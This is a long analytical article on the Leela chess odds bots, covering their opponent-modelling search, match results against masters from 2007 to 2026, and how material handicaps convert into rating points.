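Increasing the search from 800 to 20,000 nodes, or 25 times as much computation, reduced the ordinary search's wins by more than a quarter. With search-contempt, the same increase raised the share of wins from 58% to 82%. Beyond 800 nodes, more search helped only when the engine had a reasonable model of its opponent.

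The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because Joshi does not identify the opponent or report how many games each figure rests on. If we treat the percentages as scores, the rating formula puts the best search-contempt result about 365 points above the best ordinary one. Joshi reports a gain of only about 150 points against people on Lichess, and notune puts it at 200. The difference may arise because a fixed program makes the kind of mistakes the bot expects more reliably than a varied population of humans does.

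### How the bots play

The bots' playing style follows from these methods, and much of it was already visible when they relied on contempt alone. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) reviewed games by the knight-odds bot and found that it often gave up another pawn or two, besides the missing knight, to keep the position tense. It pushed its pawns to take squares away from the opponent's pieces, until a player who was nominally a piece ahead had several pieces with nowhere useful to go.

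The knight-odds bot often traded pieces when that removed an active defender and left the opponent with passive ones, though Sadler had expected the bots to avoid every exchange. In one game, Black tried to give the extra piece back for a pawn to get some freedom, but the bot declined and kept Black's position cramped. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* adds that the bots prefer unusual pawn structures that human players have little experience with.

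At larger odds the games become long. Kaufman's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes games in which the bot started without its queen and the human without a knight. The bot often aimed for a closed position where the human could hardly make progress without giving some material back. People who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average, with only a few minutes on the clock. Human players could draw fairly easily, because a bot that is still far behind usually accepts a repetition of moves. When the bot gives up two knights instead, it keeps its queen and takes more risks.

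Players have worked out how to resist. Before winning his match against the knight-odds bot in March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara played through more than 250 of its games and set himself five rules: keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, create no lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. titotal had arrived at much the same approach against Stockfish, which did far less to prevent it.

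### Blunders and later changes to the search

The low limit on the opponent's search sometimes makes the bots play recklessly. A regular opponent complained on TalkChess that the queen-odds bot occasionally made a one-move blunder right after the opening. Kaufman thought the likely cause was the limit of 40 visits, which his team had chosen as an estimate of how well a fair opponent at queen odds would play. If few or none of those visits go to a strong reply, the engine keeps treating that reply as unlikely, even when any competent player would see it at once.

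Joshi describes a game that Leela played against itself with the limit at only 5. White had an equal position and a sound rook move, but Leela chose a pawn advance because its network initially rated the resulting position as level. A proper search rated that position −0.82, on a scale where −1 means that White is lost. Joshi found the same recklessness across whole sets of self-play games. Ordinary search produced about one decisive game for every twenty draws, but at a limit of 1, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to one.

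The developers have since softened the rule. According to Mcgowan, the search now divides its visits between the frozen replies and an ordinary search, which catches most of the blunders. The share given to the frozen replies grows as the search continues. This brings back some of the old problem, since in his words the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks. One possible fix, taken from an attack on the Go program KataGo, is to have the simulated human run a separate small search at each turn, without access to what the engine has already found.

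Kaufman says the bots now also vary their maximum number of nodes and can look up the correct result in endgames with few pieces. He also says a stronger queen-odds network replaced notune's in August 2025, followed in December by a larger one that gained about 50 rating points in tests against other programs. Kaufman writes the opening book for each handicap and tunes the settings by hand, so some of the bots' strength comes from a grandmaster's preparation.

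### What the opponent model leaves out

The simulated human is an average. *Introducing Maia* compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose individual quirks tend to cancel out. A particular person may be strong in closed positions and weak in endgames. A human odds giver who knew this would steer for an endgame, but the bot can't discover it because it uses the same network and settings against everyone and does not learn from earlier games against the same player.

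Human players learn from their games against odds bots. One TalkChess contributor had played about 1,400 of these games and won roughly a fifth. He said he used to fall for stalemate tricks in completely winning endgames but had become much better at spotting them. Jeffery Xiong, the grandmaster who won Kaufman's queen-for-knight challenge in 2026, had a losing record on his first day and credited his win to practice against the queen-odds bot.

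The developers' tests may also favour the wrong improvements. Kaufman tests new networks and search changes mainly against human-like networks, because those can play thousands of games on demand. A change that exploits a quirk of these networks would pass the test without helping against people. He also checks results against people, and his early impression was that the December 2025 network had improved at least as much against them as against the human-like networks.

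The networks also cover only a few handicaps. The queen-for-knight bot uses one trained for rook odds. The bot that plays without its knights uses a network trained for that handicap and has done almost as well against humans, although Kaufman considers its handicap slightly larger.

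## Odds matches between engines and masters, 2007 to 2026

In 2007 Rybka, then the leading chess engine, played grandmasters at pawn odds. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played it at odds in 2007 and 2008, and played a later engine, Komodo, at odds in 2017, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Komodo also gave knight odds in three matches against grandmasters. Marcogio9 puts the combined result at 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses for the engine, a third of the points. At that time an extra knight was enough to make a grandmaster the favourite.

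The Leela odds bots changed this, at least in fast games. The table lists the main matches from the engine's side. The engine is Komodo in the top row and a Leela bot in the others.

| Date | Opponent | Odds | Time control | Engine's result | Engine's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Grandmasters (three matches) | Knight | Rapid | 3 wins, 8 draws, 10 losses | 33% |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses | 30% |
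| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 83% |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 10+5 to 3+2 | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss | 68% |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses | 44% |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8 wins, 1 draw | 94% |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss | 88% |
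| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% |
| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | Queen | 3+0 | 3 wins, 1 loss | 75% |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

Comparing rows is risky because the developers changed the network, the search and the hardware between matches, and once during a match.

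### Knight odds against grandmasters in 2024

The knight-odds bot can play White without the queen's knight, which starts on b1, or without the king's knight, which starts on g1. By Sadler's count, in the month before its first match it scored 92% in 1,123 Lichess games without the b1 knight and 97% in 245 games without the g1 knight. Its opponents in the g1 games were somewhat weaker, but its performance rating was still higher in those games, at 2,901 compared with 2,818 on the Lichess scale. Losing the g1 knight therefore seems to handicap the bot less.

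Navara, rated 2,688 by FIDE, played the Leela bot on 30 March 2024 and won 7–3. The bot still relied on contempt, though it ran on a powerful machine with four graphics cards. Navara won the first two games at 5+3 so easily that he shortened the time control to give Leela more of a chance. At 3+2 he won four games, drew one and lost one. In the loss, he was still winning when Leela broke open the centre, but he had very little time left to work out a defence. His other loss was at 3+1, where he ran out of time while trying to win with his extra piece.

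Lenderman played the first network that the developers trained on odds games. He scored only 3 points out of 18, even though the games were at 15+10, which gives about five times as much thinking time as 3+2. The match was unofficial, and Marcogio9 notes that no engine had yet beaten a grandmaster in an official knight-odds match at 15+10.

Liang's match in December 2024 is the best available comparison with Navara's, because Liang's rating was only one point lower. Kaufman (2024) announced the unusual rules beforehand in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. The first to win six games would win the match, play would begin at 10+5, and Liang could ask for a different time control after every two games. Leela won the match in 14 games. All six of its wins came at 3+2, where Liang drew the other four games. In the four slower games, Liang won one and drew three.

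At a 3+2 time control, Navara scored 4.5 points out of 6 against the version with contempt, and Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the version with a trained network. Sixteen games is a small sample, but the gap is wide and the later matches are consistent with it. The developers attribute the difference to the new network, which seems right.

Slower games were still competitive. Shortly before Liang's match, an anonymous Israeli grandmaster scored 4.5 out of 9 against the bot at 15+5. Kaufman first reported a narrow loss at 20+5, but Uri Blass pointed out that the time control was wrong and that one of the defeats came from a separate blitz game. In blitz, however, almost nobody could win. Blass (2024), in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, found one player who had lost 216 games to the knight-odds bot, drawn four and won one.

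### Benjamin's classical match

After Liang's defeat, the developers wanted to know what would happen if the human had plenty of time. Benjamin agreed to play eight games over three days in January 2025, with 60 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. He was a former US champion rated 2,473, with a peak of 2,620, and had been IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. Leela always had White and started without a knight, alternating between the b1 and g1 knights. Leela took about a second per move.

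GM Joel Benjamin won a classical knight-odds match against Leela 4.5–3.5. According to Kaufman's account, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Benjamin won the first two games and led 4–3 before the last, which Leela drew from a lost endgame. He finished with two wins, one loss and five draws. The two sides scored equally when Leela played without the g1 knight, so Benjamin's whole margin came from the games in which it played without the b1 knight.

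The developers also raised the program's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes per move after the three games of the first day. Benjamin scored 2.5 out of 3 before the change and 2 out of 5 after it. Kaufman said the drop in his results could be a coincidence, and with so few games it could easily be one. But the final score still combines results against two slightly different versions of the program.

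The higher limit stayed in place for the public bot. A few days later, in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Restrepo, 2025), Kaufman wrote that the bot had since lost only two of nearly 1,500 blitz games, excluding crashes and disconnections. Nobody had beaten it at bullet in almost a thousand games since the developers installed its current network in December. Another contributor to the thread described challenging Anthony Wirig, who had earlier played Komodo at knight odds, to beat the bot once. Wirig played 169 games, at 3+0 and then at 1+1, without winning any.

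### Caruana and Nakamura

The day after Benjamin's match ended, Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played the knight-odds bot nine times at 3+2 and got one draw. By May 2025, players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games at that speed against the same version, which means around six draws and no wins.

Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura planned to play three games against LeelaKnightOdds. He won the first, lost the next two, and decided to continue until he won again. He stopped after 16 games without a second win, having drawn two and lost 13, ten of them in a row. The Spectator reported the same result, 14–2 to LeelaKnightOdds.

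Nakamura talked to an audience throughout and had not prepared any openings. Kaufman thought Nakamura could have done somewhat better with preparation and less talking, although Nakamura regularly wins strong online tournaments while talking. He played only the version of the bot without its g1 knight, which Kaufman considers the harder of the two for a human.

Nakamura also lost the rook-odds match a few weeks later, though it was closer. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura had the first move as well as the extra rook in eight of the 14 games. He won two, drew five and lost seven. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. The bot ran on a newer graphics card than in May, which Kaufman thought had helped it a little. Nakamura said the string of losses had affected his play, but both of his wins came near the end.

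He drew his bullet match at queen odds, which was a good result. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the queen-odds bot played White at 1+0 against opponents rated above 3,000 on Lichess's bullet scale, winning 338 games, drawing 50 and losing 58. Even the best human players scored less than a fifth of the points at this speed with an extra queen.

Ehlvest's four blitz games at queen odds are harder to judge. He had been fifth in the world about 35 years earlier and was still rated 2,532 at 63. He lost 3–1, though no game ended in a time forfeit. Kaufman says that Ehlvest moved as if he had two minutes instead of three, and that Ehlvest thought this was the main reason he lost.

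### Jerusalem, November 2025

Most of these matches are weaker evidence because the human had only a few minutes, often had no money at stake, and sometimes had an audience to entertain. The event at the Jerusalem chess club on 29 November 2025 avoided these problems. Nineteen players gathered there to play Leela over Lichess at 90+30, with prize money for draws as well as wins. The prizes gave them a reason to take the games seriously, and having everyone in one place ruled out help from another engine. Uri Blass organised the event and paid part of the cost. He had arranged a similar one several years before, with Komodo giving knight odds.

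Each player was scheduled to play two games. In the first round, nearly everyone got rook odds, with Leela playing White without the rook on a1, and two lower-rated players got two-knight odds. For the second round, the organisers adjusted each player's handicap based on the first-round result. Winners moved to knight odds, and one of the losers moved to two-knight odds. The others played with rook odds again.

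One home computer with a single graphics card ran up to 12 of the rook-odds games at once, and an older machine handled the rest. Leela moved at blitz speed, so few games went past two hours even though each human had 90 minutes plus the increment. Most of the humans played on real boards and entered a move online only when they were sure of it, which nearly eliminated mouse slips. One player entered a wrong move when he was about to force a repetition, and the organisers counted that game as a draw.

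Leela took 71% of the points in 31 rook-odds games against 17 humans with FIDE ratings between 1,900 and 2,463. They included two International Masters, three FIDE Masters and four players with national master titles. Twelve were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings do, so the opposition was probably stronger than their average rating of 2,166 suggests.

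Leela scored 11.5 out of 17 against the nine titled players, for a performance rating of 2,417, nearly 100 points above its figure for the whole event. Leela Chess Zero's match report describes this as normal for the odds bots. Its explanation is that Leela allows an early repetition when the opening has gone badly, and weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on. The Jerusalem results don't fit this explanation very well, since the titled players, if anything, drew more often (5 of their 17 games, compared with 3 of 14 for the others). Underrated juniors among the weaker players could explain the pattern equally well, since a junior who is 150 points better than his rating would lower the bot's performance rating.

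Leela played only seven games at the other handicaps. It won both games at knight odds, one of them against the highest-rated International Master in the field. At two-knight odds it won one, drew three and lost one, and a computer crash caused one of the draws.

The Jerusalem event is the strongest evidence on record that an extra rook can be too small an advantage against an engine, even for people with time to think. No grandmasters took part, so the result does not extend to them. The highest-rated player was more than 200 points below Navara and Liang. Nobody has yet staged a comparable event with elite players, a classical time control and rook odds.

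### Two prize challenges in 2026

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to anyone who could beat the Leela bot that starts without its queen against an opponent without the queenside knight. The challenger had to hold a recognised title, reveal their identity, have an established Lichess blitz rating above 2,500, and finish ahead over 30 consecutive games played within 16 hours. Leela had White, and each side at first had three minutes with no increment, or an equivalent mixture.

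After 300 games at that speed, mostly against International Masters, the bot had scored more than 86%. Jorden van Foreest, who had beaten Stockfish 2–1 in rapid games at two-pawn odds in 2020, gave up after three games. The International Master Kacper Drozdowski, an exceptionally strong blitz player, had the best result against the bot, with 8 points out of 30.

Kaufman then allowed a time control of 3+1 (three minutes per player plus one second per move). International Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at this speed, and it took several more days before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2,700, won the prize. He scored 20–14 in total. Felix Xie, an International Master, came second with 25–32. Two other International Masters scored around 30%, and according to the Leela Chess Zero project, nobody else came close to that, including the grandmasters Hovhannes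 Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell.

In a 70-move game, a concession of one extra second per move adds more than a minute to a player's initial three minutes. A player who is nearly out of time still gets a second back after every move.

In the TalkChess discussion *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) said that such results prove nothing because people blunder too easily in blitz, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman replied that it would be much harder to get titled players to commit to long games for small prizes. Longer games also make cheating easier to hide. Engine use is usually obvious in blitz, but a player with an hour on the clock can consult one discreetly, and an unknown amateur has no reputation to lose. These are practical reasons why the record contains so many blitz games and so few classical ones. They don't answer Whittington's objection, although Jerusalem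 partly does.

In a second challenge, which opened on 21 March 2026, the bot played without its two knights at a time control of 3+0. The prize, again $300, would go to the first titled player to lead the bot overall with at least ten wins. Kaufman expected this to take a player of Xiong's class, though Drozdowski had beaten the bot convincingly in practice games at 3+1 a few days before. The team does not seem to have announced a winner.

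### Who reports the results

Kaufman, who runs the bots, also writes most of the reports about them, and the other main accounts come from people who train the networks. They all have an interest in impressive results, and they choose which matches to write about. Kaufman did promptly report the wins by Navara, Benjamin and Xiong, and his mistake about the Israeli grandmaster made the bot look better by only one game.

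Some of the results have independent confirmation. Sadler commentated on the Navara match game by game, and The Spectator's chess columnist, Luke McShane, confirmed the knight-odds score against Nakamura. Blass, who often searches the Lichess database, found that a player well below grandmaster level had beaten the knight-odds bot twice at 15+10 shortly before the search limit went up.

Anyone can do similar checks, because the bots play on Lichess, which keeps the games. Navara's match has its own page there, and Benjamin's games are under the account name SuperEasy. The Jerusalem report links to all the rook-odds games and the two-knight-odds games. One link appears in both lists, so at least one game is under the wrong heading.

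The database can't show how seriously people were playing. Someone who loses nine quick games on a free evening may not have tried their best, and most players stop whenever they feel like it. The large totals also combine many games each from a few persistent players with a few games each from everyone else. The organised events therefore deserve more weight than the totals, even though they include far fewer games.

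### How the bots win

At rook or queen odds the bots start from a lost position, so every point they score comes from human error. The size of those errors and Leela's part in causing them vary from game to game.

The engine wins some games simply because a human with a few minutes on the clock overlooks a tactic and loses a piece. At rook odds, one such mistake can be enough, since it leaves the human almost level on material with an opponent that rarely makes mistakes. At full queen odds, the human has more room for error, and Kaufman says that the human usually has to make at least one fairly obvious blunder to lose.

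Other wins come from many small errors. Kaufman says it is hard to separate the two kinds automatically. A game may end with a crude blunder only because the human had spent nearly all their time on earlier problems. In other games the human blunders but stays clearly ahead, then gradually loses the rest of the advantage. Whittington wanted to see a collection of the bots' more impressive wins at queen odds. Kaufman had not made one and could only point to a YouTube channel that mostly features knight-odds and rook-odds games.

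Sadler illustrates the bots' style with a bullet game played two days before the Navara match. Leela was a knight down, and its Lichess opponent, rated 2,510, attacked Leela's other knight with a pawn. Leela left the knight where it was and pushed another pawn towards the black king. It lost the knight, won one back with the advancing pawn, and sacrificed several more pawns to keep the attack going. Leela promoted another pawn to a knight with check. The opponent resigned on move 27.

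That was a typical length. The knight-odds bot's games that month averaged only about 30 moves, less than half as long as human wins against the queen-for-knight bot. The player with the extra material has to play well for much longer than Leela needs to exploit one mistake.

Exchanges shorten the human's task and make the material lead relatively larger, so the bots usually avoid them. Kaufman thinks this is right against any opponent. One contributor to the rook-odds thread suggested that the bots' tricky style probably works less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, saying that the bots are clearly better odds givers than normal engines even against other engines, though the difference is greatest against programs that imitate people.

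In Jerusalem, where the humans had time to think, simple blunders were rare. Leela's 18 wins mostly came from deep tactical complications that a master can usually solve with enough thought. Leela kept creating them until the human missed something or began to run short of time. Typically, Leela's deficit shrank gradually, one serious human error made the game close, and a few smaller errors decided it.

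### How people draw and win

The easiest way to avoid losing against an engine giving odds is to close the position and wait. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, who calls himself a simple street fighter at chess, had played the queen-odds bot more than 3,400 times by May 2025. After Nakamura's match, he played 14 blitz games against the rook-odds bot and posted some of them under Kaufman's report. He drew five and won none. In one draw, he blocked the board with pawns and spent 93 of his last 103 moves shifting his king between two neighbouring squares, and Leela could not break through.

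A draw is a poor result for a person with an extra rook, and it doesn't help in a prize match that rewards only a lead. To win, the person has to open the position at some point, which is when most mistakes happen.

All five human wins at rook odds in Jerusalem followed the same general pattern. Leela complicated the game, and the human found a good way to simplify into a clearly won endgame. In one of these endgames, the human had a queen and bishop against a rook and bishop and still took a long time to win. Navara had done much the same at knight odds. In his last game he exchanged the right pieces, blocked every pawn advance that might have opened the board, and moved faster than Leela.

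Kaufman also looked up the accuracy figures that Lichess computes with Stockfish, where 100% means the engine finds no fault with any move. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with less than 97%. Some players lost with 90% to 92%, and some drew with as much as 94%. He concluded that winning with an extra rook requires near-perfect play.

This is too strong, because the 97% figure comes from only five games and the measure is partly circular. A player who starts with a winning advantage and wins has usually kept it for most of the game, so Stockfish will have found few errors. The losses are more informative. They show that a player with an extra rook, at a classical time control, can make mostly good moves by an engine's standards over a whole game and still lose through a handful of errors.

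### Opening preparation

The bots don't learn from earlier games, so a person can keep trying the same opening until it works. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, on Lichess, a player under the name ArnieChipmunk describes doing this with Black.

He had noticed that the knight-odds bot follows ordinary opening theory, unlike the versions that play without a queen or a rook. This works well for Leela when the position stays closed. In sharp openings, where the centre opens quickly, the theory depends on White having all its pieces, and Black can sometimes get a decisive advantage by knowing the line better. The bot seldom opened with the king's pawn, so he had to wait for his chances.

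He had already beaten the bot without its g1 knight. Against the version without the b1 knight he chose the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century line in which Black attacks the centre with a pawn on the third move and leaves his own king exposed. The line has a terrible reputation in normal chess, but he had published an article about it in 2020, and he guessed that Black's central pawns could become dangerous with a white knight missing. Leela played the most complicated variation, which allowed a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy had devised in the 1850s.

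Even so, he failed badly in his first few attempts. In the game he finally won, he reached a rook endgame with three extra passed pawns, which no enemy pawn could stop, and still needed dozens of moves to finish. He feared an accidental stalemate until the end.

Preparation also helped Navara, who developed one solid scheme from the bot's earlier games and used it in every game of his match. Nakamura, who prepared nothing, lost heavily. The developers can respond by changing the opening book or the network, as they often do, and opponents then have to search for a weak line again. An opponent who met the bot only once, with no record of its earlier games, could not prepare this way.

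## How rating and thinking time change what a piece is worth

A knight is worth more rating points to stronger players, so the result of one odds match does not predict all the others. Kaufman wrote in 2008 that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo to a player of around International Master level. He could give one to a student rated 1,800 and break even, which made it worth about 600 at that level. For an average eight-year-old he put it at perhaps 50. titotal quotes his explanation that weaker players are more likely to blunder away a piece or more.

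### A knight is worth more to a better player

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a beginner loses a piece for nothing on one move in ten, and a master on one move in 200. Over 40 moves, the beginner has a 1.5% chance of never losing a piece this way (0.9^40), and the master has an 82% chance (0.995^40). An extra knight at the start therefore matters less between two beginners, who will each lose about four pieces this way, than between two masters, who may lose none.

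In 2019, in the thread *Human odds games*, Kaufman offered a formula. For a 15+10 game between players whose ratings average 2,000, he thought a fair handicap was a pawn for a gap of 100 points, a knight for 500 and a rook for 700. For any other average, he multiplied these gaps by the square of the average divided by 2,000. For a knight this gives

fair rating gap = 500 × (average rating / 2,000)²

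The table compares the formula with his estimates from 2008. The giver's rating in the top row is the one his 1,000-point figure implies.

| Odds giver | Odds receiver | Gap in Kaufman's 2008 estimates | Gap from the 2019 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 1,051 |
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 | 551 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 | 320 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 | 195 |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 | 125 |

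Kaufman called the formula his best guess. It gives smaller gaps than his earlier estimates for weak players, but under both, a knight is worth at least five times as much at the top of the table as at the bottom.

Material hardly matters among players weaker than those in the bottom row. Uri Blass wrote in the same thread that he can beat some children with only a knight, a bishop and his pawns against a full set. Against the weakest children he needs only his pawns, because the children don't capture them and eventually let one promote.

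titotal had been on the receiving end of this. As a child he still lost many games to his father, a strong tournament player, when his father played without a queen. As an adult he nearly always beats Stockfish without its queen, although Stockfish is much stronger than his father. He concluded that people need to understand a game well enough to use an advantage in resources.

### Giving a knight to a copy of yourself

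The value of a knight also depends on how similar the two players are. In *Stockfish Handicap Matches*, Kaufman (2020) describes a test in which the engine Komodo played 1,000 very fast games against itself, with one side a knight down. That side won one game, drew one and lost 998, which Kaufman converted into a disadvantage of 1,139 Elo.

Ed Schröder, another engine developer on the forum, had Stockfish 11 play 1,000 games at knight odds against five older engines, whose CCRL ratings averaged about 2,700. Stockfish gave up the knight and scored 57.4%, so it would break even against an opponent rated about 2,750. That is nearly 800 points below its own CCRL rating of 3,537. Kaufman's formula predicts a gap of more than 1,200.

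Kaufman suggested that it is much harder to give a handicap to an opponent who knows everything you know than to one with very different skills. He also wondered whether anyone had taught the older engines to trade pieces when ahead, since an engine that doesn't do this would waste part of its advantage.

Christopher Whittington objected that the Elo scale can't handle scores as extreme as 99%, and Kaufman accepted that the margin of error was large. One more win for the side without the knight would have reduced Kaufman's figure by about 90 points, but the results of the two tests differ by much more than that.

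### Break-even ratings against Leela

The Jerusalem match report gives opening values that count the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. Kaufman thinks the odds bots' games have established these values fairly accurately. They measure the handicaps relative to each other, but not in rating points. For a comparison in rating points, the table gives Kaufman's estimates of the rating a human needs to break even against the Leela bots. The two rating columns use different scales.

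| Leela plays without | Opening value | Break-even at 5+3 (Lichess blitz, March 2025) | Break-even at 90+30 (FIDE, December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| Rook | 4 | 3,050 | 2,400 |
| Two knights | no estimate | no estimate | about 2,000 |
| Queen | 8 | 2,550 | no estimate |

In the blitz column, going from a knight to a rook lowers the break-even rating by 150 points for one unit of value. Going from a rook to a queen lowers it by 500 points for four units, or 125 each. A straight line fits the three ratings quite well, but it can't extend all the way to equal material. If it did, Leela with all its pieces would be rated about 3,600 on the Lichess blitz scale, and Carlsen, who was rated 3,131, would score 6% or 7% against it. That is far too high against a top engine, so the first few units of material must be worth more than 130 points each.

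Some of these estimates rest on little evidence. The March figures came from less than a week of games, because the developers had only just installed search-contempt. No human has a Lichess blitz rating of 3,200, so the figure for knight odds is an extrapolation. For classical games, Leela Chess Zero's match report bases its figure of 2,600 partly on a single win against an International Master. In Benjamin's eight games in January 2025, the knight-odds bot had a performance rating of only about 2,430. It would now be close to 2,600 if search-contempt added as much at knight odds as Joshi reported at queen odds. At two-knight odds, the bot had a performance rating of 1,743 over five games in Jerusalem. Kaufman's figure of 2,000 is a guess that allows for the fact that three of them were against underrated players aged 12 or 13.

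The exchange rate also changes as engines improve. In 2019 Kaufman wrote that a player just short of master strength could beat a top engine at rook odds even in slow blitz, such as 5+2. By March 2025 he thought perhaps only the five best blitz players in the world would win a match at rook odds at 5+3. He recalled that in classical chess, the engines of a decade earlier could barely give knight odds to players rated 2,100.

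### A forecast based on 200 Elo per pawn

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, predicted results at queen odds using a fixed number of Elo points per pawn. It put AlphaZero at about 3,500 Elo and a pawn at about 200 points, and concluded that AlphaZero would play at about 1,500 without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should therefore beat it easily, since the rating formula gives a player with a 1,000-point advantage an expected score of 99.7%. The post's subtraction treats the queen as ten pawns, but even at eight pawns the grandmaster's expected score would be about 97%.

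The figure of 200 comes from a 1999 article in which Kaufman used a large collection of games to work out the rating difference equivalent to each kind of material advantage. He counted only advantages that lasted at least three full moves, to exclude pieces that a player was about to win back. Players also give up material on purpose in return for other advantages, so he assumed that the side behind had compensation for half of its deficit on average. This assumption, which he admitted was arbitrary, doubles the value of a pawn from about 100 rating points to 200. The result describes a pawn lost for nothing in the middlegame of an ordinary game, and was never meant to apply to an engine that starts without a queen.

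Stockfish did far worse at queen odds than a straight line predicts. Subtracting nine pawns' worth of rating points from its 3,549 leaves about 1,750. Against a player of that strength, titotal, rated 1,100, should have scored about 2%. He scored 90% over ten games, which puts Stockfish without a queen at about 720, though allowing for luck it could have been as high as 1,060.

The Leela queen-odds bot did far better, at least in blitz. Kaufman's break-even rating of 2,550 is on the Lichess scale, but he added that at 5+3 a typical International Master (FIDE 2,400) should outscore the bot and the bot should outscore a typical FIDE Master (2,300). A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then be about 150 points better than the bot and score about 70%. Leela's developers have since improved the bot, and Ehlvest, rated slightly above 2,500, lost to it at 3+0.

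So the same assumption overrates one engine by about 1,000 points and underrates another by several hundred. The post's conclusion about AlphaZero may well be correct, because AlphaZero, like Stockfish, has no model of a weaker opponent. Its broader claim, that even an intelligence beyond all human ability could not overcome a missing queen, fails for blitz. Longer games are harder for the engine. Kaufman, a 78-year-old grandmaster, generally loses to the queen-odds bot at blitz but generally wins at rapid. Neither Benjamin's match nor the Jerusalem event included games at queen odds.

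### Data from 14 larger handicaps

The LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* uses games played on Lichess at 14 handicaps, from two missing knights to a missing queen and both rooks. For each handicap and speed of play, the author grouped the games by the human's Lichess rating and plotted how often people in each rating band won. There were usually too few bullet or classical games to draw conclusions from. Some bands are also unrepresentative, including one where a single user had played more than a thousand games.

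When a reader asked how Leela's rating changes with the size of the handicap, the author used logistic regression to estimate a break-even rating for each handicap, at which the human has a 50% chance of winning. This method fits an S-shaped curve to the wins and losses against the human's rating, and the break-even rating is the curve's midpoint. The regression also estimates the curve's steepness from the games, whereas the Elo formula fixes it.

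The midpoint is reliable only if the data include players on both sides of it. At the smaller handicaps, very few people were strong enough to win half their games, so the curve had to extend beyond the data. The author thought these estimates were clearly too high, citing the blitz figure for two knights as an obvious case. All the others seemed too high as well, by perhaps a couple of hundred points, and the author asked readers not to share the graph without that warning.

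The general bias probably arises mainly because people stop or move on to a harder setting once they start winning. Suppose someone loses ten games while learning how to beat the bot, wins the eleventh and leaves. Their recorded score is 9%, though they might now win half the time. Similarly, one commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, needed about ten attempts to beat the bot when it played without its bishops and knights.

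Leela always moves quickly, and people also tend to copy its speed. The author suspected that this makes them play worse than they would against another person. Another commenter pointed out that the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch, so people may resign games they would otherwise continue. All three effects make Leela look stronger.

A player with a blitz rating of about 2,470 reported that he lost his first few games to the queen-odds bot at 5+3, worked out how to play against it, and continued for about 70 games until he had won more than half. This suggests a break-even rating close to Kaufman's 2,550, although stopping as soon as he was ahead slightly inflated his score.

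The number of missing pieces may matter as well as their total value. The near-beginner thought he won because Leela had only a queen and two rooks left, and after one or two trades he could check every move it had. He expected to lose if Leela gave up a queen and a knight instead. Both handicaps are worth 12 points by the usual count, but giving up the queen and knight leaves Leela two more pieces to make threats with. The Leela developers also report that it does much better without its queen than without its two rooks, though the rooks are worth only slightly more by the usual count. That comparison isn't quite fair, because they have trained a network for queen odds but not for two-rook odds.

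### Blitz and classical

The Jerusalem report compares the rook-odds bot's results at two different speeds. The blitz figures come from 59 games against identified grandmasters in the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2,714. Most were played at three minutes plus two seconds per move, and all took place after the developers installed search-contempt. Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, scoring 75% of the points. That gives it a performance rating of 2,909, which is 195 points above its opponents' average. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and an average rating of 2,166, Leela's performance rating was 2,321.

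The difference is 588 points. Kaufman says people are usually estimated to play about 500 points better at 90+30 than at 3+2, and he concluded that odds games widen the gap. There are too few games to support that conclusion. With 59 games in one group and 31 in the other, luck alone could have moved the difference by about 140 points either way. Counting only the titled players in Jerusalem raises the classical figure to 2,417 and reduces the difference to 492.

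The opponents were also 548 rating points apart. According to the report, the odds bots normally perform better against stronger opposition, so some of the gap may come from the players' strength rather than their thinking time. The Jerusalem games also had prize money, while many of the blitz games were casual. A fair test would have the same people play the same bot at both speeds, and nobody seems to have run one.

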